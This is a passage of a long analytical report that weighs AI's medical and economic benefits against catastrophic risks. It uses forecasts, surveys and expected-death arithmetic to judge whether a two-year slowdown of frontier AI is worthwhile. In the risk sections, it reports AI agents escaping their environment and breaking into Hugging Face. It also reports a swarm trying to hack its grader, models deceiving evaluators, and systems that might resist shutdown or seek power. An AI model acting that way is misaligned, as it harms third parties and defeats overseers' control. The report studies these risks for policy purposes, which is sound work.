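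Biologists may wait days for cells to grow, months for an experiment on animals, and years to learn whether a treatment helps people. The main question about AI in medicine is to what extent better thinking can make up for slow experiments.

### Amodei's forecast of a compressed century

Amodei gives a well-known optimistic estimate in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that can do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them. He expects medicine to make as much progress in the 5 to 10 years after such AI exists as human scientists would have made in 50 to 100 years.

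He starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as often. As evidence, he observes that the same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. And since most discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once.

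Amodei doesn't expect AI to make such discoveries a hundred times as often, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and each takes time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year.

The argument has some weaknesses. Successful scientists attract money, equipment and gifted students, so repeated success is not purely a sign of skill. The potential of CRISPR is also easier to see in hindsight than it was in the 1980s, when it was one of many curiosities in bacteria, most of which have never led to a treatment. Cleverer researchers would presumably choose better among them, but nobody knows whether they would choose ten times as well.

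Others think the forecast is too cautious. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. If it keeps improving and energy production grows enormously, researchers could use sheer computation to solve many problems that are now out of reach. In biology, for example, a sufficiently good simulation of the body might replace slow experiments. But building that simulation would first require collecting data and testing the model against real patients.

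In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeats one of the most optimistic forecasts of AI's medical benefits, that it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He still argues for slower progress, because he thinks these benefits are worth waiting a little longer for. He believes that an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers use the time well.

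### From a discovery to a patient

Suppose it takes five years to find a drug and eight years to test it in people. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for the testing. If AI finds the drug ten times faster, the total falls by about a third, from 13 years to 8.5. AI could also find many more drugs at once, so far more would eventually reach patients, but even the earliest would take 8.5 years. For a century's worth of progress to reach patients within 5 to 10 years, the trials have to become much shorter too.

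Amodei thinks clinical trials can be faster. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number of patients needed does fall with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and he thinks about a year could be enough for other highly effective drugs. But the vaccines were an unusual case, because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers soon saw whether vaccinated people fell ill less often, and governments were paying heavily for speed. Even an excellent drug for slowing ageing or preventing dementia might take many years to show a benefit.

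Regulators would also have to change how they work. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulatory systems, and warns that a large increase in AI-designed drugs would overwhelm them. He suggests that regulators prepare to accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests. They could also allow control groups built from existing data, so that trials need fewer volunteers. But Roland reports that in 2025 the full development time for new drugs rose to match the longest of the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because companies struggled to enrol patients, and the gaps between trials grew.

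After approval, someone still has to make the drug and get it to the people who need it. A year after regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Manufacturers couldn't make enough at first, and rich countries had bought most of the supply. Some existing treatments still don't reach everyone. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, although bed nets and drugs costing only a few dollars can prevent or cure it.

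Amodei is less confident about solving this problem than about inventing cures. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Corruption and weak institutions make the problem harder to solve, and some people distrust treatments that work. AI might help by planning deliveries or making poor countries richer. But a better drug may not reach people who are dying because they never received an existing one.

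### Forecasts of economic growth

Estimates of AI's effect on the economy differ even more than those for medicine. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives an estimate near the low end. It multiplies the share of work that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on that work. Earlier studies suggested that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks in the US economy, and that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4 percent, productivity would rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 percent, over the decade. This would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year.

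At the high end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), find it plausible that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, though they don't claim high confidence. Growth of around 30 percent a year would double the world's income in less than three years instead of more than twenty.

Such growth is possible in their models because AI removes a limit on the supply of workers. Today a company can buy more machines, but it needs people to run them, and the population grows slowly. If AI can do people's work, companies can spend their profits on more computers, which do more of that work and produce more profit. Some of these computers also do research, which makes the rest more productive. As long as new ideas do not become too hard to find, growth keeps accelerating until something else runs short, such as energy, materials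 or land.

The two forecasts differ mainly in their assumption about how much of the work AI can do. Suppose an economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and AI does a share s of them for free. Everyone then moves to the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If AI does half of the tasks, output doubles. At 90 percent it rises tenfold, at 99 percent a hundredfold, and at 100 percent human labour no longer limits it. With Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, output would rise by less than 5 percent even if AI did those tasks for free. The real economy is more flexible, because people can buy more of what becomes cheap, but the tasks AI cannot do still limit total output.

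Acemoglu's figure of 4.6 percent was probably too low by 2026. Much of the evidence behind it concerned early chatbots, while AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei adds that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its own successors. Models of explosive growth depend on this kind of feedback. But it has appeared first in software, where developers can test an idea in minutes. Drug development has not sped up, and the world economy has been growing at only about 3 percent a year. People who expect explosive growth have to show that the feedback will spread to factories, farms and hospitals.

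The two forecasts imply very different losses from a two-year slowdown. On Acemoglu's figures, incomes would be about 0.13 percent lower than at full speed until the delayed gains arrived. If AI would have raised growth from 3 to 30 percent a year, incomes on any given date during the boom would be about 37 percent lower (1 − (1.03/1.30)²). But people would still grow richer very quickly, and would reach the same income two years later. Jones's model, discussed later, lets us weigh such gains in income and longer lives against the risk of extinction.

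### Lives lost to a two-year delay

A government can estimate the number of deaths caused by a delay by multiplying four numbers:

Lives lost = yearly deaths × share preventable once the technology matures × share of this that depends on frontier AI × years of delay

About 62 million people die each year. If mature technology could prevent 20 percent of these deaths and half of this gain depended on frontier AI, a two-year delay would lead to 62 million × 0.2 × 0.5 × 2, or 12.4 million, more deaths. If all deaths were preventable and the whole gain depended on frontier AI, the delay would lead to 124 million more deaths.

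The share that depends on frontier AI is easy to overlook. It excludes the benefits of specialised programs like the Swedish mammogram reader and of existing models. It also excludes lives that today's drugs could save if they reached patients. If only 5 percent of deaths were preventable and a fifth of that gain depended on frontier AI, 1.2 million more people would die because of the delay. Someone who shares Amodei's hopes might instead assume 60 percent and 80 percent, which gives about 60 million deaths.

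A delay postpones all the benefits, so most of the deaths it causes happen long after the slowdown. Suppose frontier AI at full speed would start to save lives ten years from now, and the number saved each year would then rise steadily for 20 years before levelling off at 6.2 million. The table shows how the loss builds up.

| Years from now | Lives saved per year at full speed | Lives saved per year after a two-year delay | Total lives lost to the delay so far |
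|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.6 million | 0 | 0.6 million |
| 20 | 3.1 million | 2.5 million | 5.6 million |
| 30 | 6.2 million | 5.6 million | 11.8 million |
| 32 and later | 6.2 million | 6.2 million | 12.4 million |

In this example, about 124 million people die during the two-year slowdown, but none of them die because of it, because the medicines that might have saved them would not have existed yet even at full speed. The figure of 170,000 deaths a day therefore measures the harm of delay only if we assume that AI will eventually prevent every death and that none of these deaths would be prevented without frontier models. Bostrom's scenario of 1,400-year lives comes close to the first assumption, but Amodei's forecast of cures for most major diseases does not.

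The formula also assumes that a two-year delay in AI delays treatments by two years. If regulators already have more drugs waiting than they can handle, new ones would join the end of the queue, and finding them two years later might make little difference. A government could also offset the delay by safely cutting two years from the seven or eight that drugs spend in the regulatory system. It could save even more lives by making the same reform without slowing AI, but if it would only attempt the reform together with the slowdown, patients might lose nothing overall.

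Since nobody knows the two shares, the government should work out the loss in each possible case and then average the losses. Putting an average guess for each share into the formula can give the wrong answer when the shares tend to be high or low together. They probably do, because AI powerful enough to cure most diseases would also be hard to replace with simpler tools. Suppose there is an even chance that the shares are 10 and 20 percent or 60 and 80 percent. The average shares, 35 and 50 percent, give a loss of about 22 million lives. But the losses in the two cases are 2.5 million and 59.5 million, which average 31 million.

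## Estimating the risks: from ordinary harms to extinction

A government that has estimated how many deaths an AI slowdown might cause also needs to estimate how many it might prevent. AI's possible harms range from a wrong answer to human extinction. They differ in how much damage they could do and in whether people could repair it. Society can manage a reversible harm by measuring the damage and changing the rules, but it may not get the chance to do that after an irreversible one, so it has to rely on forecasts.

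### Four kinds of harm

| Harm | Possible size | Can people repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday harms, such as fraud, bad advice and discrimination | Many separate losses, which can add up to billions of dollars | Mostly, by compensating victims and fixing or withdrawing the system |
| Misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons | From one company's data to a pandemic | They can rebuild computer systems, but cannot recall a virus |
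| Concentration of power | A country, or possibly the world | With difficulty, because the people in power control the means of removing them |
| Loss of control over AI | From a damaged network to human extinction | Only while they can still shut the system down |

These categories overlap. For example, a criminal might release an AI agent that then escapes the criminal's control.

There are good records of some everyday harms. In 2025 the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, more than double the figure for 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The figures don't show how much of the increase was due to AI. The institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026, and the median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. An extra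 $24 billion a year would be a serious harm, but a rich country could bear it while improving its defences.

The evidence on misuse is best for cyberattacks, where models have already beaten AISI's hardest test network. Biological weapons are harder to study, because researchers can't ethically test whether AI helps volunteers start a pandemic. Evaluators can measure whether AI helps people with harmless parts of the work, but they can't be sure how well this predicts what a real attacker could do.

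Evidence about concentration of power consists mostly of arguments and forecasts. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, but AI might do their work instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. Two of the ten, China and Russia, already are. Countries have recovered from dictatorship before, but a regime with constant AI surveillance might last much longer.

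The most striking evidence on loss of control is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

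The incident is good evidence that capable agents can do serious things nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that they could resist a determined effort to stop them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

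People mean very different things by a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which panellists answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave several risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and inequality and unemployment, more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm even with pragmatic precautions. But an event could count as catastrophic if it caused $100 billion in financial losses, which humanity could easily survive, so these figures can't be compared directly with estimates of the chance of extinction.

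### Surveys of AI researchers

The simplest way to estimate the probability of extinction is to ask people who know the technology. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Some were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

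Such a wide range suggests that the researchers have no shared method for answering the question. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Jones (2025) notes in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* that the median was 5 percent for some versions and 10 percent for others. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the broader complaint that speculative scenarios distract people from present harms such as discrimination. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who led the survey replies that critics have underestimated its robustness because they misunderstand its methods, but even a robust survey can only measure what researchers believe.

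Later surveys have asked more about attitudes than probabilities. In mid-2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent said AI has more benefits than risks, 33 percent that the two are roughly equal, and 9 percent that the risks are greater. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) takes the survey as a sign that most researchers are not worried about extinction, but someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a 5 percent chance that it will kill everyone. The survey also predates models that reason at length before answering. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted,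 or the two surveys may have asked different people different questions.

Individual researchers sometimes give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they cover different periods and only Williams's is conditional. Alarming estimates also attract more attention than reassuring ones, so the best-known estimates are not a fair sample of opinion.

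Agreement can be misleading too. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, with a median of 10. The models' answers varied much less than the researchers' did, but they aren't independent estimates. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or the like.

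### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by giving people time, opponents to argue with and rewards for accuracy. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) debated threats to humanity for several months. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

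The table compares the median forecasts for AI that Hadshar reports with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Forecasters | AI kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, by 2100 | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
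|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 2% | – |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% | – |

In 2022 the AI experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. Part of the disagreement was about whether powerful AI would arrive at all. When participants were told in a later questionnaire to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do.

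Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. This would favour the low estimates if people who are better at predicting opinions are also better at predicting events. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who have often discussed such questions.

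Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions, 38 of 172, now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four such tests, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

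These misses weaken any low estimate that relied on slow progress, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither was more accurate than a forecast that nothing would change. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. A forecaster who was right about mathematics may understand AI's abilities well and still misjudge how governments will respond to them.

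The 2026 panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Both groups thought that if it happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. The panel answered before the summer of 2026, when Amodei says progress became drastically faster, so the dates it forecast may already be too late.

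The chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity is 8 percentage points lower in the scenario with slow progress, but that gap probably exaggerates what a two-year slowdown would achieve. AI might progress slowly because the technology had reached its limits, in which case the most dangerous systems might never exist, whereas after a slowdown developers would still build them, only later. A tenth of humanity is 820 million people, so each percentage point of reduction saves at least 8.2 million lives in expectation. If the slowdown achieved a tenth of the 8-point reduction, it would save at least 6.6 million lives in expectation.

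### Estimating the risk step by step

Instead of asking for a single number, one can break a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI that seeks power in ways its developers did not intend. He considered systems that are highly capable, can plan and understand how having power would help them. Hadshar gives his first four steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

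1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build tempting ones that would (40 percent).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion (65 percent).

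Multiplying these gives 13.5 percent. The remaining steps are that humanity permanently loses power over its future and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's overall figure was about 5 percent, so he must have given these two steps a combined probability of a little under 40 percent.

This method lets critics say exactly where they disagree, and it makes the estimate easy to update. Companies now sell capable AI agents, so the first two steps look far more likely than they did when Carlsmith wrote. If we treat both as certain and leave the rest unchanged, the estimate rises from 5 percent to nearly 10. The Hugging Face incident supports the third step, because a leading company failed to prevent unintended behaviour in agents it wanted to use. It provides less evidence about the fourth, since the damage was nowhere near $1 trillion.

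Small changes to the probability of each step can greatly alter the result. With six steps, probabilities of 90 percent each give 53 percent overall, 70 percent each give 12 percent, and 50 percent each give less than 2 percent. People tend to avoid numbers close to 100 percent even for nearly certain steps, which makes the product too low. They also underestimate the total if they judge each step separately and overlook that the earlier steps make the later ones more likely. On the other hand, the list may leave out a step at which people would notice the problem and fix it, which would make the product too high. Carlsmith's model also covers only one route to disaster, so an estimate of the total risk would have to add others, such as a person using AI to start a pandemic.

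### Combining forecasts that disagree

A government that consults several forecasters has to decide how to use their answers, which can differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

If one forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent, the arithmetic average is about 10 percent. Another method is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product. The odds are 0.25 (1 to 4) and about 0.001, so their geometric mean is about 0.0158, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.6 percent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the same two forecasts give about 820 million expected deaths by the first method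 and about 130 million by the second.

The arithmetic average is appropriate if we think one of the two forecasters understands the situation but don't know which. The risk is then equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent, which averages to about 10 percent. Even someone who is 90 percent sure that the sceptic is right should put the risk at about 2 percent (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20), which is about twenty times the sceptic's figure.

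The geometric mean makes more sense if both forecasters are making noisy estimates of the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also handles new evidence consistently. If both learn something that multiplies their odds by four, the geometric mean of their odds also rises fourfold, while the odds given by the arithmetic average rise only about threefold. However, the geometric mean depends heavily on the lowest forecasts. If the sceptic says 0.001 percent instead of 0.1, the combined figure falls from 1.6 percent to about 0.16, although few people can tell such small probabilities apart. A single answer of zero makes the combined figure zero, and some researchers in the 2023 survey gave that answer.

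Many reports use the median because a few extreme answers hardly affect it. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's. But a median can hide a worried minority. If 51 people say 0.1 percent and 49 say 20 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is almost 10 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that turning survey answers about when AI will arrive into a single forecast also requires several judgement calls.

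For expected deaths, the arithmetic mean is usually the better starting point, because the people who give high estimates have serious arguments and might be right. A government can then repeat the calculation with the geometric mean. If the slowdown is worthwhile under one mean but not the other, the decision depends on a judgment about how far to trust the sceptics.

### Allowing for mistakes in the argument

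Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that a very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. They were writing about safety assessments such as those for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. The full probability of a disaster X, given an argument A for its safety, is

P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

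Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 5 percent. The case where the argument is right contributes about 0.000001 to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong contributes 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The total is about 0.05 percent, 500 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

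Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 was also one in a million. They gave only a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and AI has since progressed faster than they expected. If there is a 1 percent chance that their reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is just 0.1 percent, the total risk is about 11 in a million, which is still small but eleven times their estimate.

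The correction also applies to people who are confident of disaster. If someone argues that extinction is 95 percent likely, but the argument has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 5 percent, the overall probability falls to 77 percent. This change is large, but not 500-fold. Doubt about arguments matters most for probabilities very close to zero or one.

The result depends on how high the risk would be if the argument failed, and that figure is usually a guess. Sceptics can fairly object that 5 percent is too high. If a proof that a new toaster is safe turned out to be flawed, we wouldn't conclude that the toaster had a 5 percent chance of ending the world, because we have other reasons to think toasters are harmless. We have fewer such reasons for superintelligence, since nobody has built anything like it.

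### Why only the benefits build a track record

Clinical trials, such as the Swedish one on breast cancer screening, add to the evidence on AI's benefits. No such study can measure the chance of extinction, because nobody would survive the first case to record it.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If a hundred similar trials pass without a disaster, we can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of disaster per trial is below about 3 percent. Lowering this limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a disaster. AI models are not similar trials, because each generation is more capable than the last. The safety of a hundred chatbots is therefore little evidence that the first system able to survive an attempt to shut it down would be safe.

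Officials who consider only measured effects will therefore favour AI too much, because they will count the cancers it finds but leave out the risk of extinction. Those who accept any frightening story because nobody can disprove it will be too wary of AI. Smaller failures can provide evidence about larger risks. Engineers learn about plane crashes partly from near misses, and incidents like the one at Hugging Face can show how often agents exceed their instructions and how quickly people stop them. But this evidence is incomplete. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) sets out the case for regulation, including supporters' claim that frontier models have deceived evaluators in controlled tests. If a model can tell when people are testing it, good behaviour in tests is less reassuring.

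### Why large benefits and large risks go together

According to AIPI, supporters of regulation also argue that the AI abilities now speeding up drug discovery make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. A model that can predict how proteins interact could help terrorists cause disease as well as help chemists stop it. An AI autonomous enough to run a laboratory could also act against its operators.

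A numerical example illustrates Jones's warning against being hopeful about the benefits and relaxed about the risks. In the earlier example, a two-year delay results in the loss of 59.5 million lives if AI is very powerful and 2.5 million if it is not. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second, and the delay removes a tenth of that risk in each case.

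| | Lives lost to the delay | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI | 59.5 million | 82 million |
| Less powerful AI | 2.5 million | 0.8 million |

The slowdown is worthwhile if AI is very powerful, but slightly harmful if it is not. Someone who combined the first row's benefits with the second row's risk would compare 59.5 million lives with 0.8 million and reject the slowdown, but neither row describes such a world. Combining the second row's benefits with the first row's risk would exaggerate the case for the slowdown.

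Some of AI's benefits can be had without all of its risks. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein structures but cannot decide to break into a company. Aguirre's proposal for specialised tools depends on there being many more such cases.

### The case for very low estimates

Some people think the chance of extinction is far below even the superforecasters' figure. Hadshar cites Fodor's estimate of 0.0005 percent by 2120. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the same period at 10 percent, but his figure includes disasters that leave survivors.

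Sceptics in the tournament stressed that killing everyone would be hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to find them. The worried experts partly agreed, since their median estimate for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Others replied that an AI might not need to find people to kill them if it changed the environment for its own purposes, for example by lowering the Earth's temperature. An existential catastrophe could also happen without extinction.

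Sceptics also doubt that AI would have a motive to harm people, because machines don't hate anyone. The usual reply is that a system can do harm without hatred. It might resist being switched off so that it can finish its task, or use up resources that people need. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had no known hostility towards the company.

A third argument is that people would react in time. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is a good reason to expect less harm if AI progresses gradually, but a weaker one if AI increasingly builds its own successors, because governments may then have months instead of years to respond.

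For decades, as sceptics also point out, people often predicted powerful AI too early. But on the tournament's resolved questions about AI progress, the forecasters expected slower progress than actually occurred.

These arguments support the view that extinction is much less likely than a lesser disaster. They don't justify a figure like one in a million, which would require near certainty that at least one of these barriers will hold against systems nobody has yet built. Even the sceptical superforecasters did not treat the danger as negligible. When the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce various existential risks, they gave AI the largest share.

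Jones uses a range of 0 to 2 percent for extinction over roughly the next decade, with 1 percent as the main case, and considers this relatively conservative. For comparison, he puts the mortality risk from COVID-19 at about 0.3 percent. Earlier we supposed that a two-year slowdown would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. To do that, the slowdown would have to remove a tenth of the risk if the risk is 1 percent, but only a hundredth if it is 10 percent.

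## Putting benefits and risks in one unit

A slowdown can cause deaths by postponing medicines and prevent them by making extinction less likely, so the simplest common unit is a human life. If, as before, a two-year slowdown leads to 12.4 million more deaths, that is 0.15 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. The slowdown's break-even risk is therefore 0.15 percentage points, meaning that it saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than that, for instance from 5 percent to 4.8 percent.

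The table gives the break-even risk for the earlier estimates of lives lost. The last two columns show what share of the total risk the slowdown has to remove.

| Lives lost to the slowdown | Break-even cut in extinction risk | If the total risk is 1 percent | If the total risk is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 0.015 points | 1.5% of it | 0.15% of it |
| 12.4 million | 0.15 points | 15% of it | 1.5% of it |
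| 59.5 million | 0.73 points | 73% of it | 7.3% of it |
| 124 million | 1.5 points | Impossible | 15% of it |

Someone who expects AI to prevent every death and sees a 1 percent risk of extinction should oppose the slowdown, however well developers use the time. Someone who expects the same benefit but sees a 10 percent risk should support it if two years of safety work would remove about a seventh of that risk.

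In these figures, the death of a 90-year-old counts as much as the death of a child. Counting years of life instead can change the answer, because disease mostly kills old people, while extinction would kill people of every age. If the delayed medicines would have given each of the 12.4 million people ten more years, the slowdown loses 124 million life-years. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion life-years, so the break-even risk falls from 0.15 points to about 0.04. But if AI would let everyone live for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's scenario, each person who dies during the slowdown loses 1,400 years, the same as each person killed by extinction, and the break-even risk is 1.5 points again.

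### From lives to money

Neither unit includes income. To compare money with deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, the amount people or governments will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people each pay $100 for a safety measure that will prevent one death among them, though nobody knows whose. Together they spend $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use.

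On Acemoglu's figures, the slowdown would make incomes about 0.13 percent lower until the delayed gains arrived. The United States produces about $86,000 per person a year, according to Gilson (2026), who wrote about Jones's research for Stanford's business school. The average American would therefore lose about $110 a year, or $1,100 over ten years. At $10 million a life, $1,100 is worth the same as a change of 0.011 percentage points in the risk of death. If the slowdown lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that reduction is worth $10,000 to each American, about nine times the lost income.

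The method works well for small risks and small sums but fails for large ones. Most people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, while hardly anyone could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. The method also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same, which is unrealistic if AI might make people 50 times richer. For changes that large, economists need a utility function.

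### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines that society can switch on a powerful AI and choose how long to run it. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a chance δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To simplify the math, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year.

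Let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes c. Running the AI for one more year brings an expected loss of δ × v(c) and a gain of g. The loss and the gain both apply to everyone and to all later years, so the size of the population and the discount rate cancel out. Society should therefore keep the AI running until

v(c) = g/δ

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, which is $10 million divided by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption (v is about 6). If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10. Society should then run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

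How long this takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Jones uses the utility function from the start, but adds a constant, ū, so that being alive is better than being dead, which has zero utility. The value of a year of life is then v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. If we measure consumption as a multiple of today's American average, log utility (γ = 1) gives v(c) = 6 + ln c. For v to reach 10, ln c must reach 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold. With γ = 2, the formula becomes v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57 percent.

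| γ | How long the AI runs | Consumption afterwards, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
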